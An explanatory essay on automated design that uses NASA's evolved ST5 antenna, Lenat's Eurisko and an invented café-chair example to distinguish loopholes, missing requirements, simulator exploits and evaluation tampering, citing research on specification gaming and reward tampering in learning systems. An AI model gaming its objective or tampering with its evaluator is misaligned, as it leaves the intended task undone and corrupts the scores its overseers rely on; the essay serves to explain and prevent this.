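# The Evolved Antenna and Eurisko: How Automated Design Met Its Stated Objectives in Unexpected Ways

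## Automated search and the gap between what is asked and what is wanted

In automated design, a computer program searches for a design that a person would otherwise draw. Engineers specify what the design has to achieve, and the program produces candidates, often thousands, and scores each one. The engineers then take the best. This method has produced useful hardware, but also many designs that scored very well and were useless, because the score measures only the requirements that someone thought to specify.

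Discussions of this problem often cite two early cases. On 22 March 2006 NASA launched its Space Technology 5 mission, three small satellites carrying an antenna with an odd bent-wire shape produced by an evolutionary algorithm, a search method modelled on breeding. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who ran the search, report that the antenna met the mission's requirements and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. In 1981 and 1982 Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, helped design two imaginary fleets that won the national tournament of a science-fiction war game. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes the program's discoveries as loopholes that the game's designers had not foreseen, with little bearing on real naval design.

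People tend to treat the evolved antenna and Eurisko's fleet as one story about machines that follow instructions exactly but fail to do what was wanted. Whether the two cases belong together depends on some distinctions that are easier to see in the example of a chair than in an antenna or a fleet.

### The generate, score and select loop

Suppose a furniture firm wants a light chair for cafés and sets a computer to find one. The firm writes two rules. The chair, set up for use, must hold a load of 120 kg on its seat. Its score is 10 minus its weight in kilograms as shipped, and a chair that fails the load test scores 0. An ordinary 4 kg café chair would score 6. A formula like this, which turns a candidate's measured behaviour into the number that decides its survival, is a fitness function. An evolutionary algorithm then runs as follows:

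1. The program makes a first population of, say, 200 chairs by joining struts at random. Nearly all of them collapse.
2. A simulator loads and weighs each chair, and the fitness function gives it a score.
3. The program keeps the 40 best and discards the rest. In the first round a chair might survive with a score of 1, because it weighs 9 kg and happens to stand up.
4. The program copies the survivors with small random changes (a longer leg, a missing strut) and splices parts of one into another, until there are 200 chairs again.
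5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the best score clears a target or no longer rises.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers in the field, names replication, variation and selection as the three ingredients of evolution. It compares the fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses in the hope of faster foals. In SpaceNews, Jason Lohn, one of the NASA antenna's designers, similarly described how the software began with random antennas and kept those that came closest to the performance the team had asked for.

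The procedure moves a strut at random and keeps the change if the number goes up. None of the five steps involves knowing what a chair is. The procedure can still surprise the people who wrote every line of it because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, the only way to find out what many programs will do is to run them.

### Search guided by heuristics

Eurisko also tested candidates in a simulator, but it produced them using heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next. In the chair search, every change is random, and the only trace of past trials is the surviving chairs.

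*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes two uses for heuristic rules. Some prune a search by ruling out implausible moves. Others propose plausible moves, which matters more when the space of possibilities is too large to work through. One rule of the second kind, from Lenat's earlier mathematics program AM, was to take an interesting operation on two things and study what happens when both are the same. Applied to multiplication, this rule leads to squaring, and applied to addition, it leads to doubling.

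The microchip work allows a rough comparison of search with and without heuristics. Eurisko first searched systematically through three-dimensional arrangements of small blocks of material and found few useful designs, though one week-long run produced a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. When heuristics guided the search, a rule favouring symmetry led almost at once to a small device that computes two logical functions together, which Gibbons built in his laboratory in April 1982. This is a single comparison by the program's own developers, and its baseline was exhaustive search rather than evolution, so it doesn't show how much heuristics gain over the chair firm's method.

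Eurisko also wrote new heuristics as it ran. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the cycle: gather data about whatever is new, look for regularities, form and test conjectures, define concepts that make the good conjectures shorter to state, and occasionally compress the experience into a new rule. In the fleet game, Eurisko at first changed candidate fleets at random. Later, rules drawn from simulated battles narrowed the changes it would try. Like a population of chairs, Eurisko's heuristics were a record of which designs scored well, but they were also a record, often a faulty one, of what the winning designs had in common.

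Still, the score decides the outcome in both methods. Lenat and colleagues called the fleet simulator the "natural selection" mechanism. Good heuristics help a search reach a high score sooner, but they don't make the score a better measure of what its designers wanted.

### Purpose, specification and evaluator

The chair firm's *intended purpose* is what it wants, a light chair that customers can sit in and staff can carry. Its *specification* is the written objective, here the two rules about load and weight. Its *evaluator* is whatever computes the score. The firm uses a simulator, but an evaluator could also be a test suite, a measuring instrument or a person.

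The first of two possible gaps lies between the purpose and the specification. It is nearly unavoidable, because the rules are much shorter than a full account of the purpose would be. Lehman and colleagues find that experimenters often overestimate how well a numerical measure captures the success they have in mind. In one of their cases, an evolved lens system met the formal specification and beat earlier published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

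The other gap is between the specification and the evaluator. Lenat gives the example of a program that forms theories of physics by experimenting in a Newtonian simulator. It can only rediscover Newtonian mechanics, however many experiments it runs, because the simulator implements no other physics. Similarly, in the chair search, "weight" and "strength" are whatever the simulator computes under those names.

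A purpose also has to belong to someone. A student who enters a chair in a contest judged by the firm's formula has a different purpose from the firm, and could be delighted with a chair that the firm would reject.

### Five ways to a high score

Say the firm runs its search five times and gets five winners, each of which beats the ordinary chair's 6.

The lattice chair is a crooked mesh of struts on three unequal legs. It weighs 2.5 kg and scores 7.5. No furniture designer would have drawn it, but it serves its purpose, since customers sit in it happily and staff lift it with one hand.

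The tipping chair weighs 2 kg and scores 8. It holds 120 kg pressing straight down but tips over backwards when the sitter leans back. The firm took it for granted that a chair should stay upright and never wrote that requirement down, so staying upright did not improve a chair's score.

The water chair is a hollow plastic shell that weighs 1 kg and scores 9. It holds the load only after the buyer has poured nine litres of water into its legs, which brings its weight to 10 kg. The rules call for weighing a chair as shipped but loading it as set up for use. Each clause is sensible, but nobody at the firm had considered them together. This is a loophole because the rules permit something that their writers did not foresee and would have excluded.

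The distinction between the tipping chair and the water chair is not perfectly sharp, since any loophole can be described as a missing requirement ("weigh it full"). It is still useful, because the tipping chair really is as light and strong as its score implies and only lacks some third property. The water chair is not even light, which is what the score was meant to measure.

The rules are fine in the thread chair example, but the design exploits a fault in the evaluator, which here is a simulator. The simulator rounds the weight of each strut to the nearest 10 grams. The winning design has 2,000 struts of 4 grams each, which all round to zero, so the simulator calculates a total weight of zero and gives the chair a score of 10. On a real scale the chair weighs 8 kg, which earns a 2. A design can also exploit the evaluator's surroundings. If the firm tested real prototypes, a chair that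 stayed up only because it leaned on the laboratory wall would belong in the same category.

The last winning design describes a chair that would collapse under even a light load. The firm's design files can contain instructions that the simulator executes, and a random alteration has produced a file whose instructions write 1,000 into the table of scores. This is evaluation tampering, in which the score rises because the evaluator or its records have changed, while the task remains undone. The thread chair, by contrast, does not alter the simulator.

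Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same problem in systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In the chair example, the first would mean rewriting the formula "10 minus the weight", and the second would mean feeding it a false weight.

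| Winning design | Score recorded | Score under the written rules | Good café chair? | Specification gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice chair | 7.5 | 7.5 | Yes | No |
| Tipping chair | 8 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Water chair | 9 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Thread chair | 10 | 2 | No | Yes, in a broad sense |
| Forged score | 1,000 | 0 | No | Yes, in a broad sense |

The two columns of scores help with diagnosis. Carefully remeasuring the designs against the written rules will catch the thread chair and the forged score. The tipping chair and the water chair pass the same check, so someone who knows what the firm wanted has to use them to find the problem.

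The only good chair has the lowest recorded score, partly because the example is invented. But Lehman and colleagues report that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for an evolving population than achieving the result its designers wanted.

### What counts as specification gaming

The last column of the table follows *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. *Specification gaming* defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome." Its leading example is a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

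The lattice chair does not meet this definition, since it achieves the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues also exclude Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which no expert expected. They place such moves and the flipped block at opposite ends of a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell the two sorts apart. That seems a little too pessimistic for cases where the purpose is clear. Move 37 is easy to classify because the aim in Go is to win by the rules, so the specification and the purpose coincide, and the lattice chair is easy because people can sit in it. Cases are hard to classify when nobody has settled what the purpose was, or when two people had different purposes.

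The water chair is a clear case of gaming. The tipping chair also counts, although "gaming" is a strong word for a design that merely lacks something. Krakovna and colleagues treat the flipped block the same way, attributing it to criteria that the designers left out, such as the top face being above the bottom one. The severity of the omission matters. A chair that is cold to the touch isn't all the firm would have liked, but it still serves its purpose.

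The thread chair and the forged score are less straightforward, because neither satisfies the rules as the firm wrote them. Krakovna and colleagues nonetheless include both exploited simulator bugs and reward tampering, because they use "task specification" to cover the training environment as well as the scoring rule. They treat a simulator bug as a false assumption built into the task. For example, one simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground when its designer wanted it to walk. Tampering exploits a different assumption, that the system under test cannot affect the specification.

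Other researchers use the terms "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" differently. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, treat them as synonyms. They divide the behavior by cause into flawed scoring and poorly constrained environments, and acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also equates the two terms, but then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking, alongside reward tampering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what happens in training and "specification gaming" for what a finished model does in use.

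The mechanism is more informative to an engineer than the label because each mechanism needs a different fix. Preventing the water chair requires a better rule about weighing, and preventing the thread chair requires a simulator that doesn't round. Preventing the forged score requires a score table that design files cannot write to, and rewording the rules would not help.

### What "literal-minded" means here

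People describe all these cases as "literal-minded", a term the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied to magic in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He retold W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Magic, Wiener wrote, grants what people ask for, regardless of what they meant. He expected the same of machines that learn. He warned that such a machine, set to win a war game, would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival.

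Applied to automated search, the word means that only the terms of the specification shape the design. It does not imply that the program thinks. A literal-minded person could understand what a speaker meant but follows the words anyway, whereas the chair search has access only to the score, so it has no intended meaning to disregard. Similarly, a sieve with 5 mm holes lets a 4 mm splinter of glass through with the sand, without any cunning.

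Lehman and colleagues say that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality, though their anecdotes are full of "cheats" and "mischief". Dharna and colleagues describe agents that collected points in a dungeon game without progressing through it, and write that the agents "did not know" this was undesirable. Such language is harmless as a joke, but it can lead readers to look for a motive inside the program when the explanation is in the rules or the simulator.

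## NASA's evolved antenna: an odd shape that met its requirements

The engineers who evolved NASA's antenna published its requirements, their scoring formula and their test results, so readers can check whether the antenna did what they wanted or merely scored well. The design they documented most fully is ST5-3-10, the first they evolved for the Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. It never flew, because NASA changed the satellites' orbit while the antenna was in flight tests, and a later evolved design replaced it. ST5-3-10 is still a good test case, because a human team designed an antenna to the same requirements.

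### What NASA required

Each of the three ST5 satellites was about half a metre across and weighed about 25 kg with fuel. NASA planned to fly them in a highly elliptical orbit about 35,000 km above the Earth, where they would exchange signals with a 34-metre dish on the ground. Each satellite needed two antennas, one on its top and one on its underside. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, give the main requirements:

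| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain | At least 0 dBic from 40° to 80°, all the way round |
| VSWR when transmitting (8470 MHz) | Under 1.2 |
| VSWR when receiving (7209.125 MHz) | Under 1.5 |
| Mass | Under 165 g |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide |

Gain compares the antenna's strength in a given direction with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It is measured in dBic, a decibel scale on which 0 means equal to the ideal antenna and every additional 3 dB doubles the power. The "c" stands for circular polarisation, in which the wave's electric field rotates as the wave travels. Angles are measured from the antenna's axis, so 0° points straight out from the satellite and 90° points along its surface.

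VSWR, the voltage standing wave ratio, measures how much of the signal is reflected where the antenna meets its feed line. At a VSWR of 1, nothing is reflected. At 1.2 the antenna reflects just under 1% of the power, and at 1.5 it reflects 4%. Lohn and colleagues considered the full set of requirements difficult because the antenna had to produce circular polarisation over a wide beam and work over a wide range of frequencies.

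Beyond these minimums, NASA hoped the gain would rise from 0 dBic at 40° to 2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°. The contract went to the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, whose engineers aimed for these targets and used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound around a common axis. The mission's managers accepted the helix even though it did not strictly meet the required gain pattern, so what they wanted already differed a little from what they had written down.

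### What the engineers decided in advance

The evolutionary team worked separately from the contractor and made some design decisions before evolution began. From experience with wire antennas, they decided that theirs would have four identical arms of bent wire, each turned 90° from the next. The program designed only one arm and copied it three times. The engineers also specified the feed wire, the short piece that joins the arms to the satellite. Linden and colleagues explain that every wire segment within a run had the same thickness. The wire was 20-gauge, about 0.8 mm across, according to the bibliographic notes on Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

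The team ran two evolutionary algorithms within these limits. The algorithms differed in their encoding, which is the form a program uses to store and alter a candidate design.

One algorithm evolved arms that could not branch and stored each arm as a list of coordinates. An arm of four straight segments took 12 numbers, three for each point that the search could move. A mutation changed one number slightly, which shifted a bend in the wire.

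The other algorithm stored an arm as a small program in a language based on LOGO, in which a "turtle" draws lines as it moves. The command forward(length, radius) adds a piece of wire and moves the turtle to its end. The commands rotate-x, rotate-y and rotate-z each turn the turtle about the named axis. For example, rotate-z(0.5236) followed by forward(1.0, 0.032) turns the turtle 30° and adds a wire 1 cm long with a radius of 0.32 mm. The commands form a tree, and wherever the tree forks, the wire forks too. Changing an early angle moves all the wire that comes after it, so a single mutation can produce a very different antenna.

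ST5-3-10 came from the tree encoding, and its program is much longer than needed to describe its arm. Two rotations are enough to set the angle between one wire and the next, but the program contains up to a dozen in a row. The score did not depend on the program's length, so removing the extra rotations would not have improved it.

### How the program scored an antenna

For the branching antennas, the program tried to make a number F as small as possible:

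F = VSWR part × gain part × outlier part

For the VSWR part, the program starts with the VSWR at each of the two frequencies. If the receive value is above 1.25, or the transmit value above 1.15, it adds twice the excess as a penalty. It counts any value below 1.1 as 1.1, so improvements beyond that point don't affect the result. It then multiplies the two adjusted values.

For the gain part, the program samples the gain every 5°, from 40° to 90° off the axis and all the way around it, which gives about 800 directions. It adds up the shortfalls in every direction where the gain is below 0.5 dBic. The gain part is 1 plus a tenth of that total.

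The outlier part starts at 1 and increases by 0.1 for each direction with a gain below 0.01 dBic, so in effect it counts the directions that fail the 0 dBic minimum.

Suppose a candidate antenna has a receive VSWR of 1.4 and a transmit VSWR of 1.18. Its gain is −0.2 dBic in ten of the sampled directions and above 0.5 dBic in all the others.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Receive VSWR | 1.4 + 2 × (1.4 − 1.25) | 1.7 |
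| Transmit VSWR | 1.18 + 2 × (1.18 − 1.15) | 1.24 |
| Gain | 1 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Outliers | 1 + 10 × 0.1 | 2.0 |
| F | 1.7 × 1.24 × 1.7 × 2.0 | about 7.2 |

A design with nothing left to improve would score 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21.

The formula penalises both VSWR values in this example even though they meet NASA's requirements, because the team set tighter thresholds than NASA did. The ten weak directions miss the minimum gain by only 0.2 dB, a shortfall of less than 5% in power, yet they multiply the score by 3.4. If a mutation raised them to +0.3 dBic, the outlier part would drop to 1 and the gain part to 1.2, and F would fall to about 2.5. Gain above 0.5 dBic in any direction doesn't improve the score further. The formula therefore favours an antenna that is adequate everywhere over one that is excellent in most directions and poor in a few. A satellite needs the first kind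 if its ground station could be in any direction. The formula doesn't include NASA's preference for 2 and 4 dBic at the wider angles.

The algorithm that used coordinates had a simpler formula. It squared the shortfall from a target of 3 dBic in each direction from 40° to 80°, then added up the squares for both frequencies. A direction with 2 dBic added 1 point to the penalty and a direction with 0 dBic added 9, so deep dips in the pattern were penalized heavily. The formula left out VSWR, so the search could have settled on an antenna that reflected much of its signal.

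The omission doesn't seem to have done much harm. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2004), in *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on Nasa's Space Technology 5 Mission*, report that the team built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm and that the two performed very similarly. A design may still meet a requirement that was left out of the score, but engineers have to check, because the score doesn't measure it.

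### Guards against false success

The program evaluated every candidate in a simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC4). Each satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths wide, so modeling it in full for every candidate would have been too slow. The team instead simulated each antenna as if it stood on an infinite flat sheet of metal. An evolutionary algorithm could in principle have found a shape that worked only on such a sheet, a false success like the thread chair.

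As one precaution, the team simulated the promising designs again on a metal surface with the shape and size of the satellite's top. These simulations took longer, but only a few designs needed them.

The team added another rule to allow for imprecise construction. Nobody can bend a wire to exactly the angle in a computer file, so the program evaluated each antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and recorded the worst result. For example, if an antenna scores 1.3 as drawn but 6 when one joint is slightly off, its fitness is 6. Lower is better, so it probably doesn't survive. The rule should also weed out many designs that exploit a quirk of the simulator, if the quirk appears only at one exact geometry. Lohn and colleagues also noticed that antennas evolved with this noise tended to perform well over a broader range of frequencies.

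The team aimed for a gain of 0.5 dBic, although NASA required only 0 dBic, to allow for errors in the simulation. If NEC4 overestimated the gain in some direction by 0.4 dB, a design that just reached the target would still pass. The team did the same in its next project, an antenna for the relay satellite TDRS-C, setting the gain targets 0.25 dB above the required values. Globus, Linden and Lohn explain in *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element* that "simulation is never completely accurate". They also checked the winning TDRS-C design in a second, more accurate simulator, WIPL-D, before they built it. A mistake is less likely to occur in both simulators than in one, although both could still rely on the same faulty assumption.

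As the strongest check, the team built prototypes of the ST5 antennas and measured them at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room lined with material that absorbs radio waves. If a shape had performed well in simulation only because of a fault in NEC4, its measured gain would have been weak.

### How well ST5-3-10 performed

The searches were small by current standards. The tree-based algorithm kept a population of 200 antennas. The coordinate-based one kept 50, carried half of them over from each generation to the next, and stopped after at most 100 generations. SpaceNews reported that the whole initial design process took the computers about ten hours. Linden and colleagues did many runs and chose the best result to build, so ST5-3-10 does not show what a typical run produced.

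Lohn and colleagues slightly overstate the VSWR result when they describe ST5-3-10 as fully compliant with the performance requirements and cite the chamber tests as confirmation. The VSWR values they measured were a little above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once properly matched. Their explanation is plausible, but their measurements did not confirm compliance with this one requirement.

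The evolved antenna compared well with the helix in other respects. It achieved a gain of 2 to 4 dB over a wider range of angles, so the satellite could send data at full rate from more positions and might use less battery power. It needed no matching network or phasing circuit. The team estimated that designing and building the first prototype of ST5-3-10 took three person-months, compared with five for the helix. That estimate somewhat understates the effort behind the evolved antenna, because it excludes the earlier work on robots made of rods that the tree encoding extended.

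The team's publications differ on whether ST5-3-10 was better than the contractor's hand-designed helix. In 2003 they wrote that the helix did not strictly meet the requirements and that their antenna did. In a 2004 chapter they called both evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the helix. The same year, Lohn, Hornby and Linden entered the antenna for an award for results that rival human work. They used the word "comparable" again in the entry's abstract, but in the statement of why it deserves the award they wrote that the helix failed the requirements. By 2011, Hornby and colleagues were writing that both evolved antennas had "outperformed" the helix.

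These descriptions can be reconciled because the two teams optimised for different things. The contractor aimed for high gain at wide angles, around 75° to 90°, as NASA's wish list suggested, while the evolutionary team aimed for the written minimum everywhere. ST5-3-10 is the better antenna when judged by the written minimum, but there is a good case for the helix when judged by the wish list.

Linden and colleagues also report that, on a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of helices achieved 38% efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna 80%, and a pair of evolved antennas 93%. But the measurements they plot are for a different evolved design, ST5-104.33, so we can't tell from these figures how ST5-3-10 compared with the helices. The fairest summary is probably that ST5-3-10 met the written requirements and performed about as well overall.

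### Unfamiliar or gamed?

ST5-3-10 has what Lohn and colleagues call an "organic-looking" structure, one that expert designers would be unlikely to produce. Like the lattice chair in the chair example, it looks odd but does its job well. The record does not support the common view that its appearance shows a machine had understood its instructions in some alien way.

The antenna would have counted as specification gaming only if it had failed its purpose, which was to provide a working radio link. NASA's requirements covered most of what a radio link needs from an antenna, which is to send enough power in the right directions and reflect little of it. This left much less room for a shortcut than the Lego task, where the height of one face stood in for stacking. NASA had also written the requirements for human contractors, several of whom had competed for the job, and people had already had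 to design hardware to them before an evolutionary algorithm did.

A false success would more likely have come from exploiting the simulator than from tampering with the score, but the chamber measurements make it hard to believe that the simulator was exploited. No combination of the commands in the tree could have altered the recorded scores, because the commands could only turn and add wire.

ST5-3-10's gain falls off steeply within 20° of its axis, but NASA deliberately left those angles out of its requirements because the satellites would never need to point that part of the beam at the Earth in the planned orbit. Lohn and colleagues admit that the antenna is slightly difficult to manufacture without machines for bending and soldering wire, and Linden and colleagues later gave up branching arms because they had trouble building them precisely enough. This difficulty is the closest the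 case comes to the tipping chair, since the program scored tolerance to small construction errors but not ease of construction. It is a small fault, though, because the team built the antenna and it worked.

The shape is odd because of how the search finds candidates. Someone designing an antenna by hand needs to estimate how a shape will behave before building it, and helices and straight rods are easy to reason about. NEC4 can compute the gain of a crooked wire as readily as that of a straight one, so regular shapes had no advantage within the space the engineers allowed. A search would therefore produce odd shapes even if the objective were flawless. A faulty objective can also produce a normal-looking design, such as the water chair, which could look like any other plastic chair in a catalogue.

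The drawback of the odd shape is that engineers don't have the long experience with ST5-3-10 that taught them how helices fail. They therefore have to rely more on testing, and their confidence shouldn't extend much beyond the conditions they tested.

### Later evolved antennas

The same group also tried to meet a tighter specification for TDRS-C, a satellite that was to carry an array of 46 antenna elements. Each element needed a gain above 15 dBic straight ahead, above 10 dBic up to 20° away, and below 5 dBic beyond 30°. The engineers again chose the basic form, this time a Yagi antenna (a row of crossed rods along a common axis), and left the sizes and spacings to the search.

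The search was far larger than the one for ST5. The team ran about 150 evolutionary processes with different settings, refined the best antenna from each by trial and error, and then refined the best 23 again. The limits on each stage allow for about 25 million simulated antennas in total. Most of the final 23 came close to the specification, and one exceeded it. That antenna could replace both element types NASA had originally asked for, and Globus and colleagues found its measured performance largely consistent with the simulation.

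The fitness function for TDRS-C did not include the limit on gain beyond 30°. The winning design still had low gain there, as a side effect of its high gain near the centre. An antenna has a limited amount of power to radiate, so concentrating more of it forward leaves less for the sides. Leaving a requirement out of the score is much safer when physics ties it to something that is in the score. The chair firm's requirements were not linked in this way, since a light, strong chair can tip over as easily as a heavy one.

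Evolved antennas went to the Moon in 2013 on LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that studied the thin lunar atmosphere. All three of its antennas were evolved designs. That year NASA also launched IRIS, a satellite that observes the Sun, with an evolved antenna. *Comm for Small Sats* (Kuroda, Allard and colleagues, 2014) describes LADEE's communications system and lists the evolved antennas among the risks NASA accepted before launch, because the designs were new and had never flown. The communications system worked reliably for the whole mission.

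LADEE also provides the best evidence of how far an evolved antenna's performance in space can depart from its model. Tests in flight indicated a slight shift between the calculated and actual gain patterns. Kuroda and colleagues found that this made little difference because the mission had large margins. Some of that margin came from the ground stations, where controllers mainly used 34-metre dishes although the engineers had designed the link for 18-metre ones. The flight therefore shows that the antennas were good enough, with room to spare, but is weaker evidence that they were especially good. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015) make the stronger claim in *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System* that the evolved antennas provided 65% more downlink coverage and cost 44% less than the conventional antennas NASA had considered.

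### Radio hardware that engineers struggle to read

Radio engineers now apply the same loop to the metal structures on chips and circuit boards. Many of these are "passives", parts that filter, split or match signals without amplifying them. Engineers traditionally pick a textbook shape and adjust its dimensions. In the newer approach, a program divides the area into a grid and selects which tiles to fill with metal, producing a pattern rather like a QR code.

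*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a genetic algorithm, a common kind of evolutionary algorithm, that searches the possible layouts of a 15-by-15 grid of tiles. There are 2²²⁵ of these layouts, a number with 68 digits. The algorithm uses a neural network in place of the usual simulator. The network learned from about 75,000 simulated circuits, expanded to 600,000 training examples, and predicts a layout's behaviour in under a millisecond.

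The ST5 team had to worry about differences between NEC4's simulations and reality. A fast neural network that imitates a simulator adds another source of error, because its predictions can differ from the simulator's results. A genetic algorithm that tries huge numbers of layouts may well find some that the network wrongly scores as good, so it becomes more important to evaluate the winning design with a slower, more careful method.

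People also still restrict what the search may produce. The program in *Generative Deep-Learning Design of Single- and Dual-Polarized Four-Port MIMO Antennas* (2026) is limited to symmetrical layouts, much as the ST5 program was limited to antennas with four identical arms. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) argues that other restrictions made earlier generative methods impractical for real circuit boards, because those methods handled only one layer and could only make each tile all metal or all blank.

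A group at Princeton University under Kaushik Sengupta has done much of the best-known work. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produces structures of arbitrary shape within minutes. Princeton University (2025) says the group's layouts often defy intuition and outperform traditional chips. Sengupta told reporters that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," as quoted in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

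More recent work from the same laboratory suggests that "cannot" was too strong. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) starts from the problem that engineers have no established way to diagnose these layouts when they fail. It cites measurements of the electric field near a pixelated filter, which revealed current patterns resembling coupled lines and stubs. Both are textbook components, so at least some of what looks strange in these layouts may be familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement.

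Zhou and Sengupta then gave layouts to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as grids of text characters. They disabled all its tools, including calculators and simulators, and asked it to describe each layout as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of ordinary components that would behave the same way. The model correctly traced the connections between the ports in all 22 layouts. It described one evolved layout as a ladder of components that steps the impedance down, followed by an inductor. A radio engineer could check and use that description.

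The model captured the structure fairly well, but its predictions of exact behaviour were unreliable. On a standard measure of impedance error, it averaged 0.30 on the evolved layouts, compared with 0.76 for guessing 50 ohms every time. It placed features about 16% too low in frequency, and it identified the intended operating frequency of only three of the eight evolved designs.

In a harder test, Zhou and Sengupta had the model repair seven layouts from a genetic algorithm that had missed their specifications. The model could change up to twelve tiles and see up to five simulations of its edits. It improved all seven, and five then met the specification. In one layout, it identified a large area of metal connected only to ground. It changed two tiles to disconnect the metal from ground and join it to the signal path, where it could serve as a capacitor. The loss fell from 0.80 dB to 0.46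 dB, close to the 0.42 dB the model had predicted.

That layout shows that a strange design doesn't always contain a subtle trick. The genetic algorithm had missed the opportunity the plate offered, and an engineer who assumed that every odd tile had a hidden purpose would have left the layout unchanged.

It is less clear how much the model's reading of the circuit contributed to the repairs. Zhou and Sengupta ran each repair once and did not compare the model with a simple search limited to the same twelve tiles and five simulations, so some of the success may be due to trial and error. But the model's first edits, made before it received simulation results for any change, improved all seven designs and brought two within specification.

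## Requirements left unwritten: the orbit change and the second antenna

ST5-3-10 suited an orbit that the satellites never reached. NASA had planned to launch the three ST5 satellites to a high orbit as a secondary payload on a larger spacecraft's rocket, but no suitable launch became available. *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004) describes how the mission's engineers replanned it in early 2004 around its own small rocket, the Pegasus XL. The Pegasus could not reach the original orbit, so they chose an elliptical one over the poles, between 300 and 4,500 km up. The high point kept the satellites in constant sunlight, which their small batteries needed, and the low point ensured that they would fall back to Earth within 25 years.

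The engineers had already built much of the hardware and wanted to change as little of it as possible, but the antennas were harder to leave alone because the Earth would now appear in different directions. Carlisle and Webb's *Space Technology 5*, written after the mission, reports that each satellite had one antenna facing north and one facing south. When a satellite with that orientation is over the equator, the Earth is about 90° from the antennas' axis. When it is over the South Pole, the Earth is straight ahead of the north-facing antenna. The original orbit was roughly equatorial, so the angle would have stayed near 90°. In the polar orbit, the Earth would pass through the whole range of angles.

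The best ground station also changed. The orbit's high point, where contacts last longest, would drift south by about 1.2° a day, which favoured NASA's station at McMurdo in Antarctica. McMurdo had a 10-metre dish, much smaller than the 34-metre dishes in the original plan.

NASA therefore required a gain of at least −5 dBic from 0° to 40°. This was not demanding, since it is about a third of the power an ideal antenna would send in those directions. So little was enough partly because the distance was shorter. A signal from 4,500 km arrives about 60 times as strong as one from 35,000 km, which more than makes up for a dish with a twelfth of the area.

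ST5-3-10 still could not meet the requirement. Linden and colleagues explain that the symmetry of its four arms produces a null, a direction with no signal, at the zenith (0°, straight out along the axis). The arms are identical, a quarter-turn apart, and share one feed wire. Rotating the antenna by half a turn leaves it unchanged, so the field it sends along the axis must also stay the same. But that field points at right angles to its direction of travel, so half a turn also reverses it, and only a zero field can be both unchanged and reversed.

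The null therefore came from the layout the engineers chose before the search began, and no fitness function could have led the search to a four-arm antenna of this kind that worked at the zenith.

### Was anything at fault?

The null differs from the tipping chair's instability, although both involve a property that nobody had written down. The furniture firm wanted its chair to stay upright all along, but nobody needed ST5-3-10 to have gain at the zenith while the satellites were bound for the original orbit. Zenith gain became an unwritten requirement only when NASA chose the new orbit, and the engineers then wrote it down by adding −5 dBic to the specification.

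The contractor's helix is good evidence that the search did not cause the dip in gain at the zenith. People designed the helix by conventional methods for the same mission, and it had a sharp dip there too. Carlisle and colleagues expected it to work acceptably with the 34-metre dishes, where the link had plenty of margin, but not with the dish at McMurdo. Human designers can supply what a client forgot to ask for, but here there was no more reason for them to provide zenith gain than for the program to produce it.

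A better criticism of the specification is that NASA could have asked for a little gain near the zenith in case the orbit changed. NASA wrote the specification before the mission had a confirmed launch vehicle, and Carlisle and colleagues acknowledge that hardware development had gone a long way on assumptions about the rocket and orbit. The addition might not have made the antenna much harder to design, since the one that eventually replaced ST5-3-10 met the new requirement as well as the old ones.

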